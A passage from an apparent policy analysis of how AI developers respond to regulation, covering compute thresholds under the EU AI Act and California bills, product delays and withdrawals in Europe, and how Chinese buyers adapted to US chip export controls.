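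The guidelines slightly discourage safety training, because a developer just below the threshold could cross it by training its model to refuse criminal requests. Casper and colleagues would exempt this training, but they admit it can be hard to tell whether an activity only reduces risk. They would require developers to justify each exemption in an itemised report that regulators could audit.

California's SB 53 counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Like the EU's rule, it doesn't let a developer divide one model's training into stages and count each separately.

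### Revenue and cost tests

SB 53's heavier duties begin when a developer and its affiliates together have $500 million in annual revenue. Companies have less reason to stay under this revenue threshold than under a compute threshold, because doing so means turning customers away. Suppose the extra duties cost $2 million a year and a company makes 20 cents of profit on each extra dollar of revenue. It would give up at most $10 million of revenue to avoid them, so only companies that expected revenue between $500 million and $510 million would respond. A company whose revenue doubles every year will pass through that range almost at once.

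A law can also set a threshold for the cost of training. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) describes SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Its final version covered a new model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and the computing cost more than $100 million. At the time, the two thresholds were almost equivalent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that a run of 10^26 operations on Nvidia's H100 chips would cost about $104 million, including an allowance for failures. But if the price of computing had later halved, the bill would have stopped covering most new models trained with between 1 and 2 × 10^26 operations, because their training would have cost less than $100 million.

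Casper and colleagues recommend the opposite arrangement, in which passing either threshold triggers the duties. A developer would then have to stay below both to avoid them, and an error in one measure would matter less.

### Ten training runs and a notch

An invented example shows how much the notch at a compute threshold can change a forecast. Developers plan ten runs, at 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 11, 12, 15, 20 and 40 times 10^25 FLOP, and a new law imposes duties above 10^26. Five of the runs exceed the threshold, so the static estimate is five covered models.

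Now suppose that each doubling of compute adds the same amount to a model's value. A developer that shrinks its run to fit under the line loses

v × ln(plan/line)

where v measures how much the developer values extra compute. It will shrink the run if this loss is smaller than the cost of compliance, c. If c is 0.2 × v, the five developers above the line will decide as follows.

| Planned run (× 10^25 FLOP) | Loss from shrinking, as a multiple of v | Decision |
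|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.10 | Shrink |
| 12 | 0.18 | Shrink |
| 15 | 0.41 | Comply |
| 20 | 0.69 | Comply |
| 40 | 1.39 | Comply |

The law covers three models, two fewer than the static estimate. Every developer planning a training run up to 22% above the threshold will shrink it, since e^0.2 is about 1.22. Total compute across the ten runs is only about 2% less than planned, so someone who watched that total would hardly notice the response.

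The result depends heavily on c/v. If c/v is 0.05, no developer shrinks a run, and if it is 0.5, the run at 15 shrinks too. A forecaster who doesn't know this ratio should give a range of two to five models.

The formula also assumes that a developer saves nothing by using less compute. Suppose instead that computing costs $10 million per 10^25 operations, close to Clark's estimate, and that each developer had planned the most profitable size for its run. At that size, an extra 1% of compute adds as much value as it costs, so v equals the cost of the run. The developer of the run at 12 would lose about $22 million of value by shrinking it but save $20 million on computing, for a net loss of about $1.9 million. Even a modest compliance cost could therefore lead it to shrink the run. For the run at 15, the net loss would be about $11 million.

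Developers also have reasons not to shrink their models. A company that has already bought its chips may save little by leaving them idle, and a slightly weaker model may lose many customers to a rival. A company that already has one model over the line also gains less from keeping a second one under it, because, as the European Commission notes, developers can design some safety measures once and apply them to all their models. If the company planning the run at 40 also planned those at 11 and 12, complying with the law for the two smaller models might cost it only 0.08 × v each. It would then shrink neither, and the law would cover five models after all.

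### When developers expect the threshold to move

Developers plan large training runs well in advance, so their plans depend partly on what they expect the threshold to be later. The EU's future threshold has been uncertain for some time. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported that experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio supported revising the threshold. An internal Commission note listed a review of it among the priorities for 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). The July 2026 amendments to the AI Act kept the original timetable for the largest models' duties (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

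Suppose a developer plans a run of 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and thinks there is a 60% chance that the Commission will raise the threshold before compliance costs it anything. If c is again 0.2 × v, the expected cost of compliance is 0.4 × 0.2 × v = 0.08 × v. Shrinking the run would cost about 0.10 × v, so the developer trains the larger model. It would have trained the smaller one if it had been sure that the threshold would not change. Talk of raising a threshold can therefore weaken developers' response to the existing one, even if the Commission never raises it.

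### Looking for models just below the line

Economists test for responses to a notch by looking for *bunching*, an unusual number of cases just on the favourable side of a threshold. In the example above, three of the ten runs end up at exactly 10^26 FLOP, and none remains between 10^26 and 1.5 × 10^26. An economist would use the cases further from the threshold to estimate how many would have been near it without the law, then use the excess just below and the shortage just above to estimate how strongly people responded.

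The standard example comes from France, where many labour regulations begin to apply at 50 employees. In 2016, Luis Garicano, Claire Lelarge and John Van Reenen reported that unusually many firms there have just under 50 employees and unusually few have just over 50.

French firms could produce this pattern by hiring fewer people or by underreporting their staff. Reported compute figures are ambiguous in a similar way, even if every developer is honest. The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer believes it is accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 0.9 × 10^25 FLOP meets this standard even if the true figure is 1.17 × 10^25. A cluster of reported figures below the threshold could therefore come from smaller models or from how developers estimate compute.

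A convincing test on AI models would need precise compute figures for many models on both sides of the threshold. Public estimates are far too rough. Epoch AI's estimates from models' test scores are typically off by enough that a model trained with 0.95 × 10^25 FLOP could easily appear to have used 0.5 or 2 × 10^25. Developers have also trained few models close to the threshold. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only six models with estimates between the threshold and 20% above it.

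The Commission has better figures for models above the threshold, because developers must report their compute to two significant figures when they notify it. But these notifications would show only the shortage of models above the threshold. To see whether models cluster below it, the Commission would have to request technical documentation from developers of smaller models, and many open-source developers are exempt from keeping such documentation.

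The test also needs a comparison from before developers expected the threshold. EU negotiators reached their final agreement on the Act in December 2023, so models from 2024 may already reflect some response. The training compute of the largest models was also growing quickly, so an earlier distribution is a poor guide to what a later one would have been without the law. Researchers can partly address this by checking whether models also bunch at compute levels where no law applies. If they bunch just below 3 × 10^25 FLOP, the cause is probably something other than the threshold, such as the typical size of a computing cluster.

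### Why GPT-5 used less compute

Even when training compute clearly falls, regulation may not be the cause. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, days after the EU AI Act's duties began. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had probably taken less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released about six months earlier. Someone comparing the two models might conclude that the Act had led OpenAI to use less compute.

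Epoch AI gave technical and commercial reasons instead. OpenAI had found that it could improve a model more cheaply by putting more compute into the later stages of training, in which models learn to reason, than by making the first stage larger. Scaling up those later stages on a much bigger model would have taken more time and experiments, and competitors were pressing OpenAI to release something soon.

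The timing doesn't fit avoidance well either. OpenAI would have had to plan the training well before August, and using less compute would have avoided the EU's heavier duties only if the total fell below 10^25 FLOP. No American law at the time imposed duties on models above 10^26 operations. OpenAI also signed the EU's code of practice, which would be odd for a company trying to keep its best model outside the rules.

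A threshold may influence a developer even if the developer trains a model just above it, because the developer might otherwise have trained an even larger model or released the model sooner. To find out, an analyst would need to know what the developer planned before it learned of the rule. Internal budgets and reserved computing time would be better evidence of those plans than the finished model.

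### Clark's prediction about the EU

Clark estimated that training a model with 10^25 FLOP cost only about $10 million in 2024. Many companies had already spent that much on a single run, and he guessed that the French company Mistral was one of them. He predicted that the EU would have to regulate far more companies and AI systems than it had expected when it drafted the law.

The prediction looks right so far for models, although the EU published no forecast to compare it with. Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold by mid-2025, and in April 2026 Bertuzzi reported that tens more were likely to pass it in the following months. The prediction is harder to check for companies. The code's drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15, but there is no public list of notifications, so nobody outside the Commission can check whether there are more.

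Clark's prediction relied on falling costs and growing budgets and ignored the possibility that developers would shrink their models to stay under the threshold. Its success suggests that growth has outweighed any such avoidance, but does not show whether developers would have built even more large models without the threshold.

### Whether compute is the right measure

Critics worry that developers' responses will make compute a worse measure of risk. Cohere's policy primer *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) argues that it was already a weak one. Better data and training methods can make a small model more capable than a large one, and a model's danger also depends on how people use it. A model that summarises hospital patients' notes can do more harm than the same model searching a historical archive. The primer adds that a threshold gives developers a reason to look for ways to make models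 more capable without using more training compute. It draws on an essay by Sara Hooker, the head of Cohere's research lab, and Cohere has a stake in the question because it develops models itself.

One of its examples is that Meta's Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This somewhat overstates the case against compute, because Meta trained the smaller model on about four times as much text, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute. It is still a good example of a newer model doing better with less compute.

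Pistillo and colleagues agree that compute is an imprecise measure of risk, but defend the threshold as a way for regulators to choose which models to examine more closely. Developers can estimate compute before training and outsiders can verify it afterwards. Large runs are also expensive enough that universities and small companies stay below the threshold. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's research service that doesn't represent its position, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) recommend using the threshold to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They concede that the link between early-stage training compute and capability has weakened, partly because newer models use more computing power when they answer questions. Lennart Heim co-wrote both defences, so they are not independent.

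Both sides want regulators to update their thresholds, which would change how developers respond. Kumar and Manning expect 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest one. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest training run would cover about as many new models each year as Erben and colleagues have in mind. The largest known run used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the threshold would now be about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But developers would have to guess how much compute their rivals would use to predict whether their own models would be covered, and a single very large run could raise the threshold enough to exempt several competitors' smaller models.

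Cohere suggests choosing the models that score highest on regularly updated tests instead. This would catch a small model that performs unusually well, but it would also give developers near the cut-off a reason to prefer low scores. A developer could get a low score without making its model less capable, whereas training with less compute usually means accepting a weaker model.

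## Predicted exits and withheld products against the record

A developer that doesn't want to comply with a law can also keep its product out of the place where the law applies. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in London that his company would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but would stop operating in the EU if it couldn't. Two days later he wrote that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and it has stayed. Other companies have since said they would leave a place or keep a product out of it, and forecasters often use such statements to predict what a law will do. The statements cover five responses, which affect users very differently.

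### Leaving, delaying and three other responses

A company *leaves* a jurisdiction when it withdraws products that people there already use. ChatGPT was unavailable in Italy for about four weeks in 2023, but only because a regulator intervened. On 30 March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy, as *Deconstructing The Ethics of Large Language Models* (2024) recounts. The authority said that ChatGPT broke the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. OpenAI blocked Italian users, then restored access on 28 April after explaining its use of personal data more clearly and giving people a way to object to it. Someone reading the news in early April could easily have mistaken the suspension for a departure.

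A company may also delay a launch. In June 2024 Apple said people in the EU would not get Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, that year. It blamed the Digital Markets Act (DMA), a competition law that requires the largest platforms to open parts of their systems to rivals. iPhone users in the US got the first features in October 2024, and those in the EU got them at the end of March 2025.

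Some companies launch the product without one of its features. Meta paused the European launch of its assistant, Meta AI, in June 2024. The Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Meta for the whole EU, had objected to Meta's plan to train its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024), Meta publicly attributed the delay to the GDPR. When Meta AI reached the EU in March 2025, it offered text chat but could not generate images.

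A developer that publishes its models can *exclude a region by licence*. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which can process images as well as text, in the EU, because regulation there was too unpredictable. The licence for Llama 3.2, released that September, gave people living in the EU and companies based there no rights to the multimodal versions. But it let Europeans use products that companies elsewhere had built with them, so the exclusion affected European developers much more than European users.

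Finally, a company can *comply*. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* gives the example of X, which agreed to stop training its Grok model on EU users' public posts after the Irish regulator took it to court. Because X's users in Europe kept the product, this response attracted less attention than withholding it would have.

Economists and journalists often call the middle three responses *withholding*, which means not offering a product or feature in a jurisdiction, either temporarily or permanently. When a company announces that it is withholding something, even the company may not know how long this will last.

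### What happened after the announcements

The table compares the best-known statements with what followed. The delay is the time between the American and European launches for products, and the length of the suspension for Italy.

| Statement | Speaker and date | What happened | Delay in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT is unavailable in Italy | OpenAI, March 2023 | It returned on 28 April 2023 | 1 |
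| OpenAI will leave the EU if it can't comply with the AI Act | Sam Altman, May 2023 | He withdrew the remark, and OpenAI stayed | None |
| Meta AI will not launch in Europe for now | Meta, June 2024 | A text-only version arrived in March 2025 | 18 |
| Apple Intelligence will not reach the EU in 2024 | Apple, June 2024 | It reached EU iPhones on 31 March 2025 | 5 |
| Multimodal Llama models will not be available in the EU | Meta, July 2024 | Meta excluded EU developers by licence, and did so again with Llama 4 in April 2025 | At least 6 |
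| California's SB 1047 will drive engineers and entrepreneurs away | OpenAI, August 2024 | The governor vetoed the bill | Untested |
| ChatGPT's Advanced Voice mode is not yet available in the EU | OpenAI, September 2024 | It arrived on 22 October 2024 | 1 |
| Siri AI has no launch date for EU iPhones | Apple, June 2026 | It was still unavailable in early November | About 2 so far |
| Dots will exclude European Pro users at launch | OpenAI, September 2026 | They arrived on 2 December 2026 | 2 |

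The companies' statements about their next launch were accurate, which is unsurprising because they were announcing decisions they had already made. The two predictions that companies or people would leave a place depended on laws that did not yet exist, and neither came true. A forecaster should therefore trust "we will not launch this in October" much more than "we will leave if this bill passes."

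According to the think tank CEPA, Vera Jourová, then an EU commissioner, suggested that new technologies might reach Europe one or two months, or half a year, later than elsewhere. Most of the completed delays in the table fall within that range, but Meta AI's delay was three times her upper figure.

Completed delays understate the wait, however, because they leave out products that still haven't arrived. Suppose eight of ten products reach Europe after two months and the other two have not arrived after a year. The average delay is two months for the eight that arrived, but for all ten it is already four months and still growing.

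### Leaving California

SB 1047, a vetoed California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced it, that the bill could lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. Wiener replied that moving would not help a company, because the bill covered developers that did business in California wherever they were based.

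This is a strong objection to the prediction, because a company could have escaped the duties only by giving up its Californian customers, which would have cost it far more than moving an office. The bill might still have persuaded some founders that the state was hostile to their industry, but the veto makes this impossible to test.

SB 53, which California adopted a year later, is a poor substitute for that test. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all still had their headquarters in the state when it took effect in January 2026. But SB 53 is a lighter law that mostly requires disclosure, and Anthropic had supported it, so their staying doesn't show what they would have done under SB 1047.

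Even a company that left California might have done so for another reason. In July 2024 Elon Musk said that he would move the headquarters of SpaceX and X from California to Texas, and named a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity as the final reason. The next month he endorsed SB 1047. If the bill had become law, a count of the companies that left California afterwards could have included these two, even though their owner had supported it.

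### Three assistants in the autumn of 2026

In October 2026 the American radio programme Marketplace reported that three new AI assistants (Apple's revamped Siri, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots) had launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. Its guest, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, an antitrust think tank, linked the delays to the EU's rules on data protection, competition and AI.

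The report was soon out of date on dots, agents that keep working on a user's tasks between conversations. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) announced them on 29 September and excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK "at launch." OpenAI opened them to Plus and Pro subscribers in the UK 64 days later, on 2 December, as Tech.eu's *OpenAI rolls out AI assistant dots in UK* (2026) confirms. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* that the expansion also covered the EU and Switzerland.

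Faisal adds that Meta launched Muse on 8 September and still had not released it to European consumers by early December, almost three months later. Claude Duet, a similar assistant that Anthropic introduced in October as a research preview, had not reached them either. Muse's delay could turn out to be of the usual length, or it could last as long as Meta AI's did.

Siri AI has been in the longest public dispute. Apple announced in June that it would not offer the assistant on iPhones and iPads in the EU. Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* that the company gave no timeline this time. Apple said that EU regulators wanted it to give rival assistants almost unlimited access to users' devices, including the ability to read messages and make purchases. It had proposed an intermediary program, the Trusted System Agent, that would give rivals the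 same functions with extra safeguards. MacRumors' *New Siri AI Features Won't Be Available in EU Later This Year* (2026) quotes Apple as saying that it had offered to launch Siri AI while phasing in this program over 18 months, and that the Commission had refused.

The Commission disputed this account. Its spokesman said that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products in the EU, and that Apple had not developed proposals that complied with the law, according to InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026). Both sides could be right about the law, because the DMA doesn't ban Siri AI but sets a condition for launching it that Apple is unwilling to accept.

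By July, Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, had held talks with the EU's technology commissioner. iClarified's *Apple CEO Tim Cook Holds 'Constructive' Talks With EU* (2026) described them as an effort to end the standoff. *Siri AI für alle Entwickler geöffnet* reports that when Apple opened Siri AI to all app developers in November, it confirmed that EU iPhones and iPads were still excluded. In *Apple und Siri AI in der EU*, the German technology site mobiFlip repeated a podcaster's claim that the outlook was better than Apple's official wording implied, and guessed that the assistant would arrive in spring 2027.

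### A count of 375 model releases

Well-known cases are a biased sample, because journalists write about missing products and seldom about products that arrive on time. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the UK research organisation GovAI, avoids this problem by starting from a list of 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. GovAI checked when each became available in the EU and the UK compared with the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for any difference.

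GovAI found that the companies had delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta's rates were higher, at about 26% and 15%. The overall rates correspond to about 41 releases in the EU and 26 in the UK. Together these make 67, close to the 68 cases that GovAI analyses, so a model that was late in both places apparently counts twice.

GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 cases mainly to regulation. Nine had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. If regulation caused the same share of cases in the EU as overall, it delayed or blocked about 9% of releases there.

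The delays had little effect on access to the best models. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest on Epoch AI's index of capabilities. The EU waited once, for 71 days in 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus held first place. Only the website was unavailable during that time, and European companies could build products with the model through Anthropic's API from the day it was released.

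The Euronews article *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) introduces these findings as evidence that EU rules are stalling AI adoption, but the study doesn't measure adoption. A company may start using AI just as quickly if one model in nine arrives late, because it can use the other eight. The 11% also combines models that arrived a few weeks late with models that never arrived, so it doesn't show whether developers are delaying releases or keeping models out of Europe.

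GovAI's reasons are judgements based largely on companies' public statements, and its report has not been formally peer reviewed. The count also leaves out models that companies never built and products built on existing models. GovAI found no publicly released model that was late in Europe in the first five months of 2026, but the three assistants were late that autumn. Dots run on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, so a count of model releases would not include their delay.

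### Which law caused the delay

Anyone forecasting the effects of the AI Act must separate them from those of the GDPR and the DMA, but companies' explanations are often vague. When Europeans asked about Advanced Voice mode in 2024, OpenAI said it commonly checked whether a feature met local requirements, according to TechRadar's *Finally, Europe can use ChatGPT Advanced Voice mode without a VPN*. Those requirements could come from any of the three laws.

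Comparing places or products that share some laws but not others is more informative. Siri AI has been available on Macs in the EU since September 2026. The GDPR and the AI Act apply on Macs too, but the Commission has designated only the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA, not the Mac's. This fits Apple's explanation that the DMA is the obstacle better than it fits mobiFlip's suspicion that Apple hadn't finished the assistant, although German was still missing in November and would have limited the launch anyway.

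OpenAI withheld dots from an area that included Switzerland and the UK, where neither the AI Act nor the DMA applies. Both countries have privacy laws similar to the GDPR, so data protection is a more likely reason than either act. But OpenAI may also have treated all of Europe as one market for convenience.

The UK kept the GDPR's main rules after it left the EU, yet it had fewer delays than the EU in GovAI's figures. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the rules more aggressively and took longer to explain how they apply to language models. If so, companies were responding to how they expected regulators to act, and a forecaster who read only the text of the law would have predicted the same delays in both places.

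GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any model. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* that the researchers warned enforcement could change this. The Act's duties applied only in the last ten months of the data, when the Commission could not yet impose fines. The finding therefore helps correct claims about past delays but is weak evidence about the years ahead.

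Some delays would happen without any of these laws. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. It added eight other markets before announcing, about six months after the first test, that it would expand to 31 European markets. Privacy law may have slowed the European launch too, but companies often start in one country and expand from there. Attributing the whole gap between an American and a European launch to regulation would therefore exaggerate its effect.

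### Threats as forecasts and as bargaining

A company that says it will leave if a bill passes is making a conditional forecast about itself. It knows its own costs and plans better than anyone else does. But it also wants legislators to change the bill, and they are more likely to do so if they believe the company will leave. The company can therefore gain from overstating the chance that it will go, and it loses little if it later stays.

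If a company's threat to leave gets a law changed, nobody can check whether it would have left under the original version. In 2023, Altman worried that the EU would classify systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. The final Act created a separate set of duties for general-purpose models. His remark may have had little to do with that change, since many companies and governments were lobbying at the time. Either way, OpenAI's decision to stay in the EU under the final law doesn't prove that it would have stayed under the draft.

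An invented example shows how far this can distort the record. Ten companies each threaten to leave over a different bill. Four would leave and six are bluffing. Legislators find the sincere companies more convincing, so they soften the bill for three of those four and for only one of the six bluffers. The other six bills pass unchanged, and one company leaves. An analyst who looks at those six bills will conclude that 17% of threats are sincere, when the true figure is 40%. If legislators had instead softened half the bills in each group, two of the five companies facing unchanged bills would have left, and the analyst would have found the right figure.

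Companies exaggerate their threats to leave, so a forecaster who relies only on the threats will predict too many departures. Legislators give in to some of the sincere threats, so fewer companies leave than would have left under the original bills. A forecaster who relies only on these outcomes may therefore predict too few departures when a legislature refuses to compromise.

Withholding a product is better evidence than a threat, because the company gives up sales. But it can also be a bargaining move. Even if Apple could meet the Commission's demands at a bearable cost, it has a reason to keep Siri AI off European iPhones while it negotiates, because customers may blame the EU for the missing features. If the two sides reach an agreement in 2027, the length of the delay will partly reflect how long they negotiated, so it won't show how long Apple needed to comply.

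Companies also have a reason to blame a law for delays with other causes, since this makes the law less popular and hides their own problems. EU officials have a reason to deny that their laws prevent anything. GovAI's method depends on public explanations, so either kind of misstatement could affect its count of 56 cases.

### Apps that left without an announcement

Small developers rarely threaten to leave a market, because no legislator would notice if they did. The best evidence about them comes from smartphone apps. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They estimated that the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, caused about a third of the available apps to exit. In the quarters that followed, the number of new apps fell by half.

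These figures are far higher than any in the record of large AI companies, probably because some of the costs of complying with a privacy law don't depend on a product's size. A hobbyist whose app earns $300 a year will withdraw it rather than spend $1,000 on legal advice, while a company with millions of European customers will pay.

The share of apps that disappeared doesn't show how much users lost, because many apps have hardly any users. Janssen and colleagues therefore built a model of how people choose apps and how developers decide whether to launch them. They estimated that the GDPR reduces both app use and the value of apps to consumers by about a third in the long run. Much of this loss comes from apps that developers never launched, some of which would have become popular. The estimate is less certain than the count of exits because it requires estimating how good the missing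 apps would have been. It also leaves out the value of better privacy.

These rates are more relevant to small firms that build products on the largest models than to the companies that train those models. The latter are few and rich, so applying the rates to them would be a mistake. If rules drive out small firms or stop new ones from starting, neither a table of public statements nor GovAI's count of releases by four large companies will show it.

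### Later, or not at all

The Irish Times (2024) predicted in June 2024 that new rules would inevitably lead to AI services launching later in Europe, "if at all." So far, large companies' consumer products have tended to arrive late rather than never. None of the companies in the table has left the EU. Of the six products they withheld, four have arrived, three of them within six months. The multimodal Llama models are the main exception, and Siri AI and Muse could still become exceptions too.

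Even short delays matter when products change quickly. If a new version replaces an AI product after eight months, a two-month delay removes a quarter of the time people could have used it. If every version arrived two months late, Europeans would always be two months behind, even though each delay was temporary. GovAI's figures suggest that the actual loss is much smaller for models, since about 89% of releases were on time, but three prominent launches of assistants in one autumn were late.

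BEUC, a European consumer organisation, rejects the idea that the law should adapt to these launches. Its spokesman told TechRepublic that companies should make sure new products comply before they reach the EU market. On this view, part of the delay is the time a company needs to make a product lawful, and users gain protection in return, as they did when OpenAI gave Italians a way to object to its use of their data. This defence of the delay is much weaker if the European version arrives with no added protection, or if the company spent the time negotiating.

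## How chip makers and chip buyers respond to export controls

When the US government restricts chip exports, sellers and buyers look for ways to keep trading. A static estimate of such a control counts the banned chips and assumes that Chinese companies will do without them. The United States has revised its rules on AI chips several times since October 2022, often because Chinese companies were still getting the chips.

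### The rules and the redesigned chips

The October 2022 rule applied to chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Exchange speed matters because developers train large models on thousands of chips at once. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which did arithmetic about as fast as the A100 and H100 but exchanged data more slowly. The rule didn't cover the new chips, so Nvidia could sell them in China.

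*How Much Compute Does China Have?* (2026), from the China and technology newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates how many of these chips Chinese customers bought. It converts the chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak arithmetic speeds with an H100's.

| Chip | Legally available in China | Speed relative to an H100 | Chips bought | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 to October 2022 | 0.32 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
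| A800 | Until October 2023 | 0.32 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| H800 | Until October 2023 | 1.00 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| H20 | 2024 to April 2025 | 0.15 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

Chinese customers bought about two and a half times as much computing power in the first year of the controls as in the two years before. A static forecast made in October 2022 would have put their legal purchases of Nvidia's best chips at about zero. The controls may still have reduced purchases, because demand for AI chips was rising everywhere and Chinese customers might have bought even more without them.

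In October 2023 BIS replaced its exchange-speed test with one based on *performance density*, a chip's arithmetic performance relative to its area. Nvidia could no longer comply just by slowing the connections. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) explains that the revision also created a "grey zone" of slightly weaker chips, which sellers had to report to BIS in advance. To stop shipments through third countries, BIS extended the licence requirements to 43 countries.

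Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200. But Nvidia gave it a fast connection to its memory, which matters a great deal when a trained model answers requests. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for that work. The revised rule therefore limited China's ability to train models more than its ability to run them. This difference is lost when the rule's effect is reported as a single figure for lost computing power.

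In April 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence to export the H20 chip to China, which stopped sales. It relented in July, but Beijing then restricted imports of the chip. BIS went further in January 2026, when *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that it would refuse licences for chips such as the H200 with case-by-case review. Under the conditions in the Federal Register (2026), a seller can ship to China at most half as many of a given chip as it ships to customers in the United States, and an independent laboratory must test every shipment.

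If Nvidia sold a million H200s in the United States, the licensing policy would let it sell up to 500,000 in China, but that limit would be a poor forecast of sales. In April ChinaTalk still left the H200 out of its count, because nobody had confirmed the orders and they seemed to be stuck with regulators. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Southeast Asia, and BIS returned all the applications without acting on them. Forecasting sales from a change in licensing policy requires predicting what the licensing office will do, as well as what buyers want.

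### How Chinese buyers responded

ChinaTalk's count in April 2026 gives a rough idea of where China's computing power came from.

| Source | Estimate in H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Illegal imports | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
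| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Legal imports were only about a sixth of the total. The range for the total is probably too wide, because its ends are close to the sums of the low figures and of the high figures. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. A second ChinaTalk article started from the computing power that China's models would need and also arrived at about 2.8 million.

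Buyers can stock up before a control takes effect. BIS announced the 2023 revision on 17 October, and most of it took effect on 17 November, so buyers had a month to stock up. Annual purchase figures can't show how many did. The effect is easier to see in high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its AI chips and Chinese factories make in small quantities. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even with stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory and slower substitutes. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Much of Huawei's current output therefore seems to depend on supplies that may run out, and a control on memory will look weaker in its first years than later.

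Chinese companies can also use advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power abroad. According to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had long advised that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider doesn't ship anything to the customer. The practice began before the United States decided in May 2025 to shelve the AI Diffusion Framework, although Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* (2026) attributes it to that decision. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, from January 2025, an analyst was already describing ByteDance as a top customer of Oracle and other American cloud companies. The framework might still have slowed the growth of renting.

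King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated in May that renting could be adding more than 60% to China's own computing power, which would make rented chips about 38% of the total, close to ChinaTalk's 36%. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank that favours tighter controls, put the share at 24% in October. ChinaTalk lowered its estimate to about a fifth in November because it had a new model of China's total, not because Chinese companies were renting less. In April it thought the distance made rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, but by November it counted them as a third of the computing power that China could use to train its most advanced models.

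**Illegal resale.** Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 is close, but both draw on the same earlier study of smuggling in 2024, so they only partly corroborate each other. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025 while the number of smuggled chips rose by about two thirds, so much of the growth came from faster chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* adds evidence from trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

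Chinese developers have also tried to do more with fewer chips. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), from a Bank of Finland institute, describes their innovations as a response to the controls, and Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that limits on computing power and capital had pushed the industry towards efficiency. It is unclear how much this has helped. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) attributes much of China's apparent progress to *distillation*, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one. Several leading Chinese labs deny this. American developers can also copy the efficient methods that Chinese labs publish, so these methods may improve Chinese models without closing the gap with American ones.

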